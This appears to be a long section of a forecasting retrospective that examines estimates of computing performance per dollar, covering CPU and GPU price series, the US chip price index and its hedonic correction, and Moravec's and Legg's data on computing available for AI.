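That fit comes from the most careful source of the period, a 2008 report on simulating the human brain by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. To estimate when a simulation would become affordable, they used John McCallum's list of computer prices and speeds, which covers machines built around central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most software. They found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 5.9). FLOP/s per dollar, measured on LINPACK, a benchmark that solves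 large sets of linear equations, grew tenfold every 7.7 years (interval 6.5 to 9.2).

Those intervals measure uncertainty about the long-run average, and they are much too narrow to serve as a forecast. When Sandberg and Bostrom fitted 20-year stretches separately, the time for computing per dollar to grow tenfold clustered around 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years. Growth was slowest in the 1970s and 1980s, perhaps because of cheap home computers with weak processors, and then sped up again. They therefore projected a future tenfold time of 3.5 to 8.7 years, with a middle estimate of 5.6. After a decade, a dollar would buy 14 times as much computing at the slowest rate, 61 times as much at the middle rate, and about 720 times as much at the fastest.

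They also recorded how much prices varied between machines at any one time. A home-built cluster called Microwulf delivered a gigaflop (10^9 FLOP/s) for $48 in 2007, while a Sun mainframe cost at least $496 for the same speed. The choice of starting machine can shift a forecast by up to several years. They noticed that programmers were starting to run scientific calculations on graphics chips made for computer games, which might make FLOP/s grow faster relative to MIPS. None of the long series available in 2010 tracked those chips separately.

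### The shared ancestry of the older data

Several of the four or five series with similar growth rates reused the same numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Moravec published data on past computers in *Mind Children* (1988) and again in 1998, separately from his series on the computers used in AI. Nordhaus wrote in 2001 that his own data drew "heavily" on Moravec's, with some from Kurzweil's 1999 book. According to AI Impacts, most of Koh and Magee's data also came from Moravec. Agreement between Nordhaus's data and Koh and Magee's therefore provides little independent confirmation.

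The borrowed figures were also hard to check because the original sources didn't explain where the numbers for the earliest machines came from. Nordhaus asked, but got no useful answer. He and a colleague found at least partial records for 10 of the 18 earliest systems.

McCallum's list doesn't appear to draw directly on Moravec, so it offered a real cross-check. Sandberg and Bostrom refitted Nordhaus's 2001 data and found that computing per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, the same rate as in McCallum's data. This agreement was the best evidence a forecaster in 2010 had that the long-run rate was about right.

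The check works only with the 2001 version. By 2007 Nordhaus had replaced much of his material and took performance data up to 2003 from McCallum. Most analysts would prefer the newer paper, but they would then be comparing McCallum's data with itself. Even the 2001 comparison has a weakness, because records of the first computers are scarce. Nordhaus thought that the figures for 1945 to 1961 originally came from surveys by a US Army laboratory, and AI Impacts suspected that the apparently separate data sets still relied on similar sources.

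Shared data is a smaller problem for recent decades because there were more machines to choose from, but the choice of speed test matters more. Nordhaus compared two popular benchmarks on the same 30 personal computers, sold between December 1998 and November 1999. Performance per dollar improved by 46% a year on one benchmark and 27% on the other, in ordinary percentages, and the benchmarks' makers couldn't explain the gap.

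### What had changed by 2016

By the end of 2016, the published rate at which computing was getting cheaper had risen. Muehlhauser and Rieber's 2014 chart for MIRI, which extended Koh and Magee's series, rises from about 0.2 MIPS per dollar in 2000 to about 630 in 2014. That is 3.5 orders of magnitude in 14 years, or a tenfold increase every four years. The average since 1940 was a tenfold increase every five years or slightly more. As far as AI Impacts could tell, the chart covers only CPUs, and its values appear to drop sharply in the last few years.

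The March 2015 version of AI Impacts' page also estimated that the price of computing fell tenfold in about four years. The page's slower rate was added later. The page compared four data sets, but two were derived from Moravec's, and AI Impacts noted that only two had any data after 2002. For those later years, which mattered most to someone forecasting from 2016, the estimate relied on Muehlhauser and Rieber's chart and a Wikipedia table.

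The Wikipedia table listed the cheapest hardware that could reach one gigaflop at various dates. Its prices fell tenfold every 3.9 years over 54 years, and about every 3.2 years after 1997. AI Impacts distrusted the table because many entries had no citation, or one too vague to check, and editors often gave no evidence that the listed parts would actually reach a gigaflop. Only two entries were older than 1990, so the 54-year average is nearly useless.

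The 2015 price that AI Impacts had failed to confirm also affects the later rate. Prices in the table fell by 5.7 orders of magnitude in the 18 years after 1997. If the true 2015 price was ten times higher, they fell by only 4.7 orders, and the time for a tenfold fall rises from 3.2 to 3.8 years. That is still fast, so an error in this entry wouldn't explain the whole result. The table also switched from CPUs to graphics chips partway through, so some of the fall comes from a one-time move to a cheaper kind of hardware.

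A forecaster in 2016 could also have read that progress was speeding up. Nagy and colleagues tested Koh and Magee's data and rejected a constant growth rate in favour of one that increased over time. They could not say which accelerating curve was right, because a curve that bends upwards without limit, one with a sudden break and Kurzweil's double exponential all fitted about equally well. These curves gave very different forecasts. Nagy and colleagues also doubted that such growth could last.

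### The slowdown in CPUs

Later work suggests that CPU progress had slowed well before 2016. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 by matching chip prices, some recovered from archived web pages, to scores on the SPEC benchmarks, which time processors on real programs. Averaged over four versions of the test, the price of computing would take 5.1 years to fall tenfold at the 2000–2005 rate, 11 years at the 2005–2015 rate and about 71 years at the 2015–2022 rate.

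Coyle and Hampton's rates also need converting, because the percentages they give are base-10 logarithms, while Nordhaus's are natural logarithms. A "9.0%" decline in their table means 0.09 orders of magnitude a year, which is ordinary growth of 23%. If the figure were a natural logarithm, it would mean growth of 9.4%.

The physical cause of the slowdown was known in 2010. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so manufacturers could fit more of them on a chip and run them faster without overheating it. When that stopped, clock speeds stalled. Manufacturers instead put several processors, or cores, on each chip, which helps with many tasks at once but much less with a single task. The SPEC results show this difference. After 2015, the price of floating-point work rose on the test that times one task but kept falling on the test that counts how many tasks a machine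 completes.

Muehlhauser and Rieber's chart and Coyle and Hampton's data both cover 2000 to 2014, so we can compare their estimates for those years. In the chart, computing per dollar grows about 3,200-fold. Coyle and Hampton's average rates imply about 60-fold growth, and the test with the fastest growth, out of their four, gives about 180-fold.

Ordinary data errors can't explain a gap this large. MIPS ratings count simple instructions, while SPEC times whole programs, many of them on expensive servers, so the two would differ even with perfect data. The older chart may also have followed the best machines, whereas Coyle and Hampton fitted an average. Still, the 2014 chart would have badly misled anyone who used it to judge how quickly CPUs were getting cheaper for real work.

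Coyle and Hampton write in their abstract that the decline in computing costs slowed from the mid-2010s "but not earlier", but the decline in their CPU prices clearly slows after 2005. The statement fits better with the number of tasks CPUs could complete, regardless of price, and with the graphics chips they added to the analysis.

### The move to graphics chips

A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many simple calculations at once, which is useful for drawing images in games and for training neural networks, the type of program behind most modern AI. By 2017, AI Impacts had found that GPUs were substantially cheaper per FLOP/s than CPUs, supercomputers or rented cloud machines, so it measured the recent trend on GPUs alone. In November 2017, it reported that computing power per dollar was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Its 2015 headline figure was tenfold every four years.

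The two figures differ mostly because they cover different years and hardware, not because the slower one revises the faster. AI Impacts also found no sign that GPU progress had slowed between 2011 and 2017. If that is right, the slow rate already held in 2015 and 2016, and a forecaster who collected GPU prices from Wikipedia at the time could have seen it. The narrow information set for 2016 gives a tenfold improvement in about four years, and the wider one gives it in roughly 12 years.

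Later estimates for GPUs varied considerably. The Median Group, a small research organisation, published data on 223 GPUs in 2018 and found a tenfold time of five years. A 2019 study by Bergal found 14.7 years. In 2022 Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, merged the Median Group's data with another set and removed duplicates. The combined dataset of 470 GPUs, released from 2006 to 2021, gave a tenfold time of 8.2 years, with a 95% interval of 7.5 to 9.0.

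Epoch AI also says it found problems in the Median Group's estimates and that the group has since corrected them. It doesn't say whether the five-year figure in its comparison table predates the correction, so that entry should be marked as uncertain in a ledger. Epoch AI dropped all chips from before 2006 because their data sheets mostly gave no FLOP/s and nobody could tell where the recorded speeds had come from.

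### Why the GPU estimates disagree

One reason is number precision. Computers can store a number in 64 bits, 32 bits, 16 bits or fewer. Shorter numbers are less exact, but a chip can process them faster, and neural networks usually work well enough despite the loss. Most of the GPU series use 32-bit speed. AI Impacts also looked at 64-bit speed and found a marked decline over five years, because manufacturers had stopped caring about it for these chips. Some of the GPUs were up to 32 times slower in 64-bit work.

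For 16-bit arithmetic, Bergal found a tenfold time of 10 years, or 6.1 years on circuits that combine a multiplication and an addition in one step. The same study therefore supports a slow or a fast trend depending on the format. Epoch AI found little difference between 16-bit and 32-bit trends and had little confidence in Bergal's fastest figure, which was based on nine data points. But Epoch AI had 16-bit data for only 91 GPUs, and its interval for them, 5.6 to 12 years, includes both of Bergal's 16-bit results.

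The choice of chips has a clearer effect on the rate. In Epoch AI's data, the GPUs with the best value in each month took 9.8 years to improve tenfold, all GPUs took 8.2 years, and the 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for AI took 6.9 years. AI Impacts and Bergal both tracked the best value on the market, which probably explains much of why their rates are slow. Epoch AI suspects that the AI chips seem to improve faster partly because laboratories began buying better ones. The older AI chips in its data were middling value for their time and the newer ones were near the top, so the trend line through them rises faster than the hardware itself improved.

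The same problem could affect Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a chart of Epoch AI's data. It includes only GPUs that were designed for AI or used to train a model with over a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Nobody could have applied the second test in 2010, because it depends on how the chips were later used. The chart also counts only 32-bit speed, to keep old and new chips comparable, although newer chips gain much of their advantage in shorter number formats.

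The source of the prices seems to affect the trend less than one might expect. AI Impacts used manufacturers' launch prices for one series and prices from archived web pages for the other, and found that the price of computing fell tenfold every 10 to 16 years and every 12 years, respectively. The choice of product matters more over long periods. Nordhaus priced whole computers, while the GPU series price a chip or card. In late 2005 an Intel processor cost $218, and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. Nordhaus estimated that leaving out the other parts would raise the yearly fall in price over four decades from 45% to 48%.

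Nearly all the GPU figures use peak speed, which analysts calculate from the chip's specifications and which real programs never quite reach. AI Impacts thought the shortfall was roughly constant and so wouldn't alter the trend. That is a reasonable guess for single chips, but it is less safe for current AI training, in which thousands of chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. If that waiting has grown, useful computing per dollar has risen more slowly than peak computing per dollar.

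The estimated growth rate also depends on the period, even with identical data. Epoch AI fitted a single rate to its data on 470 GPUs and found that computing per dollar grew tenfold every 8.2 years. Coyle and Hampton used the same data but let the rate change in 2015. They found a tenfold time of 7.0 years before the break and 12.3 after it, although the second figure could be anywhere from about 9 to 20.

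### The newest figures

Growth is faster again in the most recent data. Epoch AI now keeps a database of over 180 AI chips, excluding CPUs, with prices at release and speeds from manufacturers' data sheets. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* analyzed these chips' speed without regard to price and found that it grew 36% a year for 16-bit operations.

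In 2026, Epoch AI published a new kind of price series. It divides the total computing speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the total spent on them, instead of giving each chip model equal weight. The series covers 24 types of chip from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, and a tenfold rise would take 5.8 years, or between 7.5 and 4.5 years across the confidence interval.

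Epoch AI adjusts for precision by multiplying each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore scores the same. Developers who switch to shorter numbers gain more operations per dollar than this measure shows.

Most AI chips have no public list price, so Epoch AI estimated what buyers paid from reported deals and executives' statements. Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips, which Epoch AI priced at what the companies pay their manufacturers. This makes the chips look like better value than they would to an outside customer. By these estimates, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the value for money of Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia's newer GB300 offers 2.3 times.

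Three years is also a short period for measuring a trend, and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, a rate that would take about 40 years to produce a tenfold improvement. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. An analyst with data only up to mid-2024 would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped.

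A comparison over a longer period gives a similar result to the full three years. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, after inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance. A dollar therefore buys 37 times as much computing after about nine years, which is a tenfold gain every 5.7 years. But this compares only two chips, and the older AI chips were middling value for their time. The gain would be smaller if measured from a 2016 chip that offered more performance for its price.

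### Ten years at each rate

If computing per dollar grows tenfold every 4 years, the rate on AI Impacts' 2015 page, a dollar buys about 316 times as much computing after ten years (10^(10/4)). If it grows tenfold every 12 years, near the middle of the 2017 estimates, a dollar buys about 7 times as much (10^(10/12)). A computing job that cost $1 million at the start would cost about $3,200 ten years later at the faster rate and about $147,000 at the slower one.

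The current rate of 49% a year falls between the fast and slow cases. It gives about 54 times more computing per dollar after ten years, which is close to halfway between the two cases on a logarithmic scale, and a cost of about $18,500 for the same job. Epoch AI's confidence interval, from 22 to 159 times, also lies entirely between the two cases. Its 2022 estimate of a tenfold increase every 8.2 years gives about 17 times.

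Over the nine years from the P100 to the GB300, a tenfold gain every four years would have meant a 178-fold gain, and a tenfold gain every 12 years would have meant less than sixfold. The actual gain was 37-fold, about five times below the first prediction and nearly seven times above the second, so the slower figure of 2017 was not simply a correction of the faster one. Sandberg and Bostrom's middle estimate from 2008 predicts a 40-fold gain. The close match is partly luck, because they derived the estimate from CPUs, which have since nearly stopped getting cheaper on Coyle and Hampton's measure, and a different kind of chip took over. But they based their wide range on how much the rate had varied in the past, and a forecaster in 2016 would have done better with that range than with the four-year figure, which was newer and stated with more confidence.

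| Source | Date public | Measure | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | July 2001 | Mixed speed tests per dollar, whole computers, 1940–2001 | 5.3 years |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Calculations per second per dollar | Shortening over time; 6.7 years fitted to his 1999 data |
| Koh and Magee | 2006 | MIPS per dollar, record machines only | Constant rate; about 5 years since 1940 as extended in 2014 |
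| Nordhaus | March 2007 | Mixed speed tests per dollar, whole computers, after 1980 | 3.6 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | MIPS per dollar, CPU-based computers | 5.6 years (5.3–5.9) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | LINPACK FLOP/s per dollar, CPU-based computers | 7.7 years (6.5–9.2) |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | 2014 | MIPS per dollar, CPUs, 2000–2014 | 4 years |
| Wikipedia | Version of 2 March 2015 | Cheapest gigaflop, CPUs then GPUs, 1997–2015 | 3.2 years |
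| AI Impacts | March 2015 | Comparison of four data sets, about 1990–2015 | About 4 years |
| AI Impacts | November 2017 | Peak 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar, best-value GPUs, launch prices | 10–16 years |
| AI Impacts | November 2017 | PassMark score per dollar, GPUs, prices on archived pages | 12 years |
| Median Group | 2018 | Peak 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar, 223 GPUs | 5 years, correction status unclear |
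| Bergal | 2019 | FLOP/s per dollar, best-value GPUs | 14.7 years (32-bit), 10 years (16-bit), 6.1 years (16-bit, combined operations) |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | Peak 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar, 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 8.2 years (7.5–9.0) |
| Coyle and Hampton | July 2023 | The same 470 GPUs, split at 2015 | 7.0 years, then 12.3 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | July 2023 | SPEC score per dollar, CPUs, 2000–05, 2005–15 and 2015–22 | 5.1, 11 and 71 years |
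| Epoch AI | 2026 | Peak bit-operations per dollar spent, AI chips sold 2023–2025 | 5.8 years (4.5–7.5) |

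## The official US chip price index and its correction

The price series in the last section came from people who gathered the prices themselves. The US government also published a price index for microprocessors (CPUs), which showed their long fall in price nearly stopping after 2007. Three economists later argued that the government's method no longer worked and that prices were still falling by more than 40% a year. Their estimate later changed too, and critics think it is much too high.

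The index was part of the producer price index (PPI), which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses to track the prices that American producers receive. It used the matched-model method, in which BLS took the chips on sale in both of the months being compared, calculated how much each chip's price had changed, and averaged the changes. Each chip is compared only with itself, so a switch to better, more expensive chips doesn't count as a price increase.

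However, a matched-model index captures technical progress only if old chips get cheaper when better ones arrive. Suppose a chip sells for $200, and a new one that is 30% faster comes out at the same price. If the maker cuts the old chip's price to $154, so that both chips offer the same performance per dollar, the index falls by 23%. If the old chip stays at $200, the index doesn't change, even though $200 now buys 30% more performance.

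A hedonic index instead compares different chips, to estimate the price of a given level of performance. In its simplest form, the analyst fits this equation to the chips on sale in two neighbouring years:

ln(price) = α + β × ln(performance) + δ × (0 in the first year, 1 in the second) + error

Here β measures how much more a faster chip costs, and δ measures the change in price at fixed performance. The yearly change is e^δ − 1, so a δ of −0.45 means a fall of 36%. Linking the yearly changes gives the index.

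### Why matched prices stopped falling

*Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) reports that the official index fell by about 50% a year from the late 1990s to 2007. The decline then slowed every year, until prices barely fell in 2012. Yet Intel, the dominant manufacturer, was still shrinking the smallest features on its chips by 30% about every two years. Scores on the SPEC benchmarks were rising by roughly 30% a year, about half the pace of the 1990s but still fast.

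Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, reject higher production costs as an explanation for the mismatch. They argue that if chips keep improving while the price of a given level of performance stays flat, each new generation must cost more than the last. But the average list price of new Intel desktop chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013. That average covers only chips with SPEC scores. New chips without scores also got cheaper, but much more slowly, from $198 in 2000–2004 to $170 in 2010–2013.

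Intel's price lists suggest another explanation, which is that Intel became less likely to cut a chip's price after introducing it. Every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 or 2001 had a price cut within four quarters, compared with about 60% of those from 2004 to 2009 and about 20% of those from 2010 to 2012. For example, Intel listed its i3-2100 at $120 from early 2011 until early 2013, then replaced it with the i3-3210, which was slightly faster, used less power and cost $117 (Adams and Sawyer, *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, 2024). A strict matched-model index would record no price change for either chip.

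Nobody outside Intel knows why the pattern changed. *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2015), the first full version of the argument, treats it as a change in Intel's behaviour and links it to weaker competition from AMD after 2006. The 2017 version is more cautious. Intel may have decided to earn more from older chips, or it may have kept cutting prices privately for large customers while leaving its public list prices unchanged.

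Byrne and colleagues also checked that the method caused the gap. When they applied the matched-model method to Intel's list prices alone, they found that prices fell 5% a year from 2009 to 2013, close to the official 6%. Their hedonic estimate used the same price lists and showed a much faster fall.

### The correction and its revision

List prices for ageing chips are a problem for a hedonic index too. If large customers got growing discounts on these chips, the list prices were too high. If there were no discounts, few people would have bought the chips, so they should count for little in the index. Byrne and colleagues had no sales figures for individual chips, so they relied on prices from early in each chip's life. Economists did something similar in the 1980s, when they suspected that IBM's list prices for older mainframes left out discounts.

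The 2015 working paper used only the price at introduction, which left as few as 11 chips for one pair of years. The published version used each chip's first four quarterly prices, so every pair of years had at least 44 observations. The table gives the average yearly percentage fall in price from both versions.

| Index | 2015: 2000–04 | 2015: 2004–08 | 2015: 2008–13 | 2017: 2000–04 | 2017: 2004–09 | 2017: 2009–13 |
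|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic, SPEC score, early prices (preferred) | 52 | 37 | 43 | 42 | 46 | 42 |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, all list prices | 40 | 33 | 22 | 40 | 42 | 27 |
| Hedonic, technical features, early prices | 43 | 1 | 21 | 41 | 18 | 14 |
| Official PPI | 48 | 29 | 8 | 48 | 26 | 6 |

The main result hardly changed between the 2015 and 2017 versions. In the 2015 version, prices fell 43% a year from 2008 to 2013, compared with 8% in the official index. In the 2017 version, they fell 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, compared with 6% in the official index. The estimates for earlier years changed more. The 2015 version shows the decline slowing after 2004, though much less than in the official index, while the 2017 version shows no slowdown.

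Two changes of method partly offset each other. Including the three quarters after a chip's introduction lowers the working paper's estimate for 2000–2004 from 52% to 38%. The published version also includes those quarters but corrects differently for the bias that arises in converting logarithms back into prices, and its estimate is 42%. The similar headline figures therefore make the estimate look more stable than it was.

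The gap between the hedonic and official indexes matters much more than small differences in these yearly rates. If a price falls by 43% a year, as in the hedonic index, after five years it is at 6% of its starting level (0.57^5), and a dollar buys about 17 times as much performance. If it falls by 8% a year, as in the official index, it is at 66% (0.92^5), and a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much. If both rates continued for ten years, the gains would be about 276-fold and 2.3-fold.

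### What a forecaster could have seen

At the end of 2010, a forecaster who looked up the official index would have seen three years of slowing price declines, with a drop of only about 6% during 2010. The narrow information set apparently included no warning that the index's method was at fault. The wider set included the data and methods needed for a correction, since Intel's price lists and the SPEC scores were public and economists had used hedonic methods on computers for decades. But the forecaster would have needed to notice that Intel had stopped cutting its list prices, which was much less obvious in 2010 than later.

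By early 2015, the Federal Reserve's chip price index showed prices falling steeply, while the official BLS index showed them nearly flat. Byrne and colleagues had warned in March 2013 that the BLS index might substantially understate the fall in prices. That same month, the Federal Reserve, which keeps its own index for measuring industrial production, adopted an early version of their hedonic estimate. Its index fell by 36% a year from 2006 to 2011. BLS stopped publishing its separate microprocessor index after March 2015 because it no longer met the agency's publication standards.

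The working paper with the 43% estimate came out in April 2015. The National Bureau of Economic Research published a plain-language summary, *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2015), in July, so a forecaster at the end of 2016 could have found the correction without being an economist. Byrne and colleagues released the revised comparison of 42% with 6% in January 2017, weeks after the 2016 cutoff. A 2016 vintage should therefore contain 43% and 8%, and the later figures belong in the ledger's "later value" column.

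AI forecasters are not known to have relied on the official index. The series they used, described in the last section, came from the prices and speeds of individual machines and chips. The known users of the official index and its correction were the Federal Reserve and economists studying productivity, who were debating whether the information technology revolution was over. An AI forecaster might have got the idea of a slowdown from that debate, but there is no direct evidence that any did.

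### Was 42% too high?

The most detailed criticism came from economists at BLS, who rebuilt the hedonic estimate from Intel's public data. When they measured quality only by SPEC's single-task "speed" score, they estimated that prices fell 45% a year for 2009–2013, close to the original result. With SPEC's many-task "rate" score instead, the estimated fall was 30%. With both scores and seven technical features, such as the number of cores and the amount of built-in memory, it was 9%. They then tried all 512 combinations of these nine variables. The average fall was about 14% a year, and using only the speed score gave the steepest fall.

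Three later Intel chips had nearly the same speed scores, 73, 71 and 72, but cost $117, $339 and $999 respectively. The cheapest had two cores and the most expensive had eight. The extra cores make a large difference to someone running many tasks but barely affect the speed score. Byrne and colleagues say the rate score gave them very similar results to the speed score, which is hard to reconcile with the 30% that BLS found.

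Adding more features creates other problems. In the BLS model with all nine variables, a higher speed score goes with a lower price in every pair of years, probably because the variables overlap so much that the model can't separate their effects. The model explains price differences very well, but that doesn't prove it values improvements correctly. Byrne and colleagues had already tried using technical features instead of the SPEC score and estimated that prices fell 14% a year. They rejected this result because it implied either that chips had improved very slowly after 2004 or that buyers valued better performance very little.

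Kenneth Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas, disagreed with them about both the features and the discounts. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, he reports that a few chip features explain 99% of the differences in benchmark performance between processors. Most of these features also affect production costs, so he argues that they belong in any hedonic model. He also compared Intel's list prices with prices on a retail website and found no significant break after 2006, which made him doubt the theory of hidden discounts. Byrne and colleagues replied that retail prices reveal little about what a large computer maker pays, citing a report that Intel paid Dell $4.3 billion in rebates between 2003 and 2007.

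Part of the disagreement is about what the index should measure. In the published regressions for 2009–2013, a chip with twice the SPEC score sold for about six times as much or more (β is around 2.6 or higher, and 2^2.6 ≈ 6). The hedonic index therefore treats a doubling of speed as much more than a doubling of value. This may suit an economist who wants to know what buyers would once have paid for today's chip. A forecaster who wants to know how much computing a dollar buys needs a plain ratio of performance to price, which improved more slowly.

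Figures from Adams and Sawyer allow a rough check without a regression. Among Intel chips priced between $200 and $299, the average score on the PassMark speed test rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, a 3.2-fold gain, or about 11% a year at a roughly constant price. The hedonic estimate of a 42% annual price decline implies a nearly ninefold gain in just the four years to 2013. The check is crude because it uses a different benchmark and includes later years, when progress may have been slower. But the tenfold fall that Coyle and Hampton report for CPUs over the 11 years from 2005 to 2015 also works out at only 19% a year.

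Byrne and colleagues were probably right that the official index missed much of the fall in prices, since even the BLS model with nine variables has prices falling faster than 6% a year. For performance per dollar, though, 42% looks much too high, and a range of 10% to 30% a year fits the other evidence better.

### The new official method

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) eventually adopted its own hedonic method. According to its *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018), the method began with the data for January 2018 and at first covered only desktop microprocessors. The model compares neighbouring quarters and always includes the PassMark score. BLS chooses the other variables each quarter by testing which combination best predicts the prices of chips left out of the calculation. The first result was a 0.7% price rise.

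BLS economists also applied this method to earlier data and found that the microprocessor index would have fallen by 39% in total between January 2009 and March 2015, compared with the published 31%. They concluded that the old index had probably understated the fall, but not dramatically. However, they had adjusted only the desktop chips, and thought that adjusting notebook and server chips too would have made the fall steeper.

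In January 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed the method again to correct for the bias from converting logarithms back into prices, the same technical step that had altered Byrne and colleagues' results (*PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors*, 2024). The method now also covers notebook and server chips. Adams and Sawyer tested it on simulated data and found that its simple model did better than more complex ones when there were few chips to compare, though the simple model may be more biased.

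BLS applied the new method only to new data, so the official microprocessor index still shows prices almost flat for 2009–2015. Anyone who uses those figures to test old forecasts has to take the correction from the research papers.

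## Computing power used for AI, as seen from 2010

Cheaper chips helped AI only to the extent that researchers used more computing, so a forecaster in 2010 also needed to know how much they were using. No series of training compute from before 2011 is known. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier work on the subject, and the oldest study of such trends it lists dates from 2018. The machine learning researcher Shane Legg's December 2009 forecast cites no such series, and neither does Brundage's paper.

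This evidence comes from later reviews and old forecasts, not from a full search of the literature before 2011, so somebody could find a forgotten table in a thesis or technical report. Until then, the narrow information set for 2010 contains only substitutes.

### Moravec's chart of AI computers

The closest substitute is a chart of the computers that AI researchers worked on. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that a single AI program had about 1 MIPS available from 1960 to 1990. The figure then doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. *AI's Sudden Boil*, an undated later version of the chart, continues the series to 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

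Computers improved enormously between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers used the improvement to buy cheaper machines rather than faster ones. In the 1950s the few AI centres had some of the largest machines in existence, such as the IBM 704, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. The PDP-10, the standard AI computer of the 1970s, ran at just under 1 MIPS. A Vax offered the same speed for $100,000 in the early 1980s, a Sun-3 workstation for about $10,000 in the mid-1980s, and a personal computer for $1,000 by 1990. Funding had shrunk while the number of research groups grew, so the gains in efficiency went into equipping more groups with less money (Moravec 1998, *The big freeze*). Once a 1-MIPS machine cost so little, nobody had a reason to buy anything cheaper, and further progress went into speed.

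Beliefs about how much computing power AI needed also played a part. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs.

Chess was the main exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS. For any task other than chess, the machine had about 1,000 MIPS.

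The chart is approximate. Growth from 500 MIPS in 1998 to 1,000 in 2000 is one doubling in two years, whereas yearly doubling would give two. Yearly doubling from 1990 would also put the typical AI computer of 1992 at 4 MIPS, but Moravec mentions elsewhere that the computer on his desk that year had 20. Sandberg, who later worked on the 2008 brain simulation report, objected that MIPS ratings depend heavily on the benchmark and the type of processor. Moravec answered that the benchmark suites he used for recent machines usually agreed to within a factor of two. Errors of this size hardly matter for a thousandfold rise, but they make the chart a poor guide to the growth rate over periods of a few years.

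### The typical machine or the largest one

The journal also printed comments on Moravec's article, including a long exchange with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whose computer set the pace of progress. If it was the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it was the largest computer that any AI researcher could use, Moravec had given no data on it. Hanson thought that some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, which contained thousands of small processors, before 1990.

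Moravec drew on his own experience with those machines in his replies. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot mapping program on one with 4,096 processors. Communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, which two ordinary workstations could have matched. The real supercomputers were mostly used to design nuclear weapons or break codes.

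Moravec accepted that pooling equipment would give more computing power to those who remained. Giving all the equipment to 1% of AI sites would multiply their computing power by 100, a lead of about seven years if computing power doubles every year. But he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's own logic, pooling would speed up progress even with that cut.

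Moravec then sketched a model in which a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. They reach the goal in year 20. If ten researchers share the same computing budget, they have enough power in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do the necessary trial and error. Hanson replied that the model still lacked a formula for how the rate of discovery depends on both the number of researchers and their computing power. Neither of them had such a formula when the argument ended.

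Hanson also questioned whether speed was the right thing to measure. Chess, speech and handwriting recognition had improved along with computers, but many researchers had avoided these problems because they seemed to depend on computing power, and had worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received far more computing power, but maintained that in practice computing power determined the rate of progress.

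A forecaster in 2010 would have seen very different growth in computing power depending on whether they looked at the typical machine used for AI or the largest. The typical machine had not become any more powerful in the 30 years to 1990, while the number of move sequences that chess machines could explore had grown ten-million-fold in about 40 years.

### Supercomputer rankings and Legg's forecast

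There were good data on the largest computers, although they had little to do with AI. The Top500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by their LINPACK speed. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, plotted estimated LINPACK scores for the fastest computers of the previous 50 years. He added two machines already under construction and, more speculatively, a first machine with 10^18 FLOP/s in 2019. Judging from articles on Top500 and similar sites, he considered this a mainstream expectation. Going from the machine with 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s that he expected in about 2011 to one with 10^18 FLOP/s in 2020 would require speed to double about every 19 months.

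AI researchers could rarely use the machines in such a series. Moravec noted in 2004 that several supercomputers could already do more than 10 trillion operations per second, his earlier estimate of what a human brain does, but that none was available for robotics. A forecaster who used the fastest machines to estimate the computing power available for AI would have overestimated it by several orders of magnitude.

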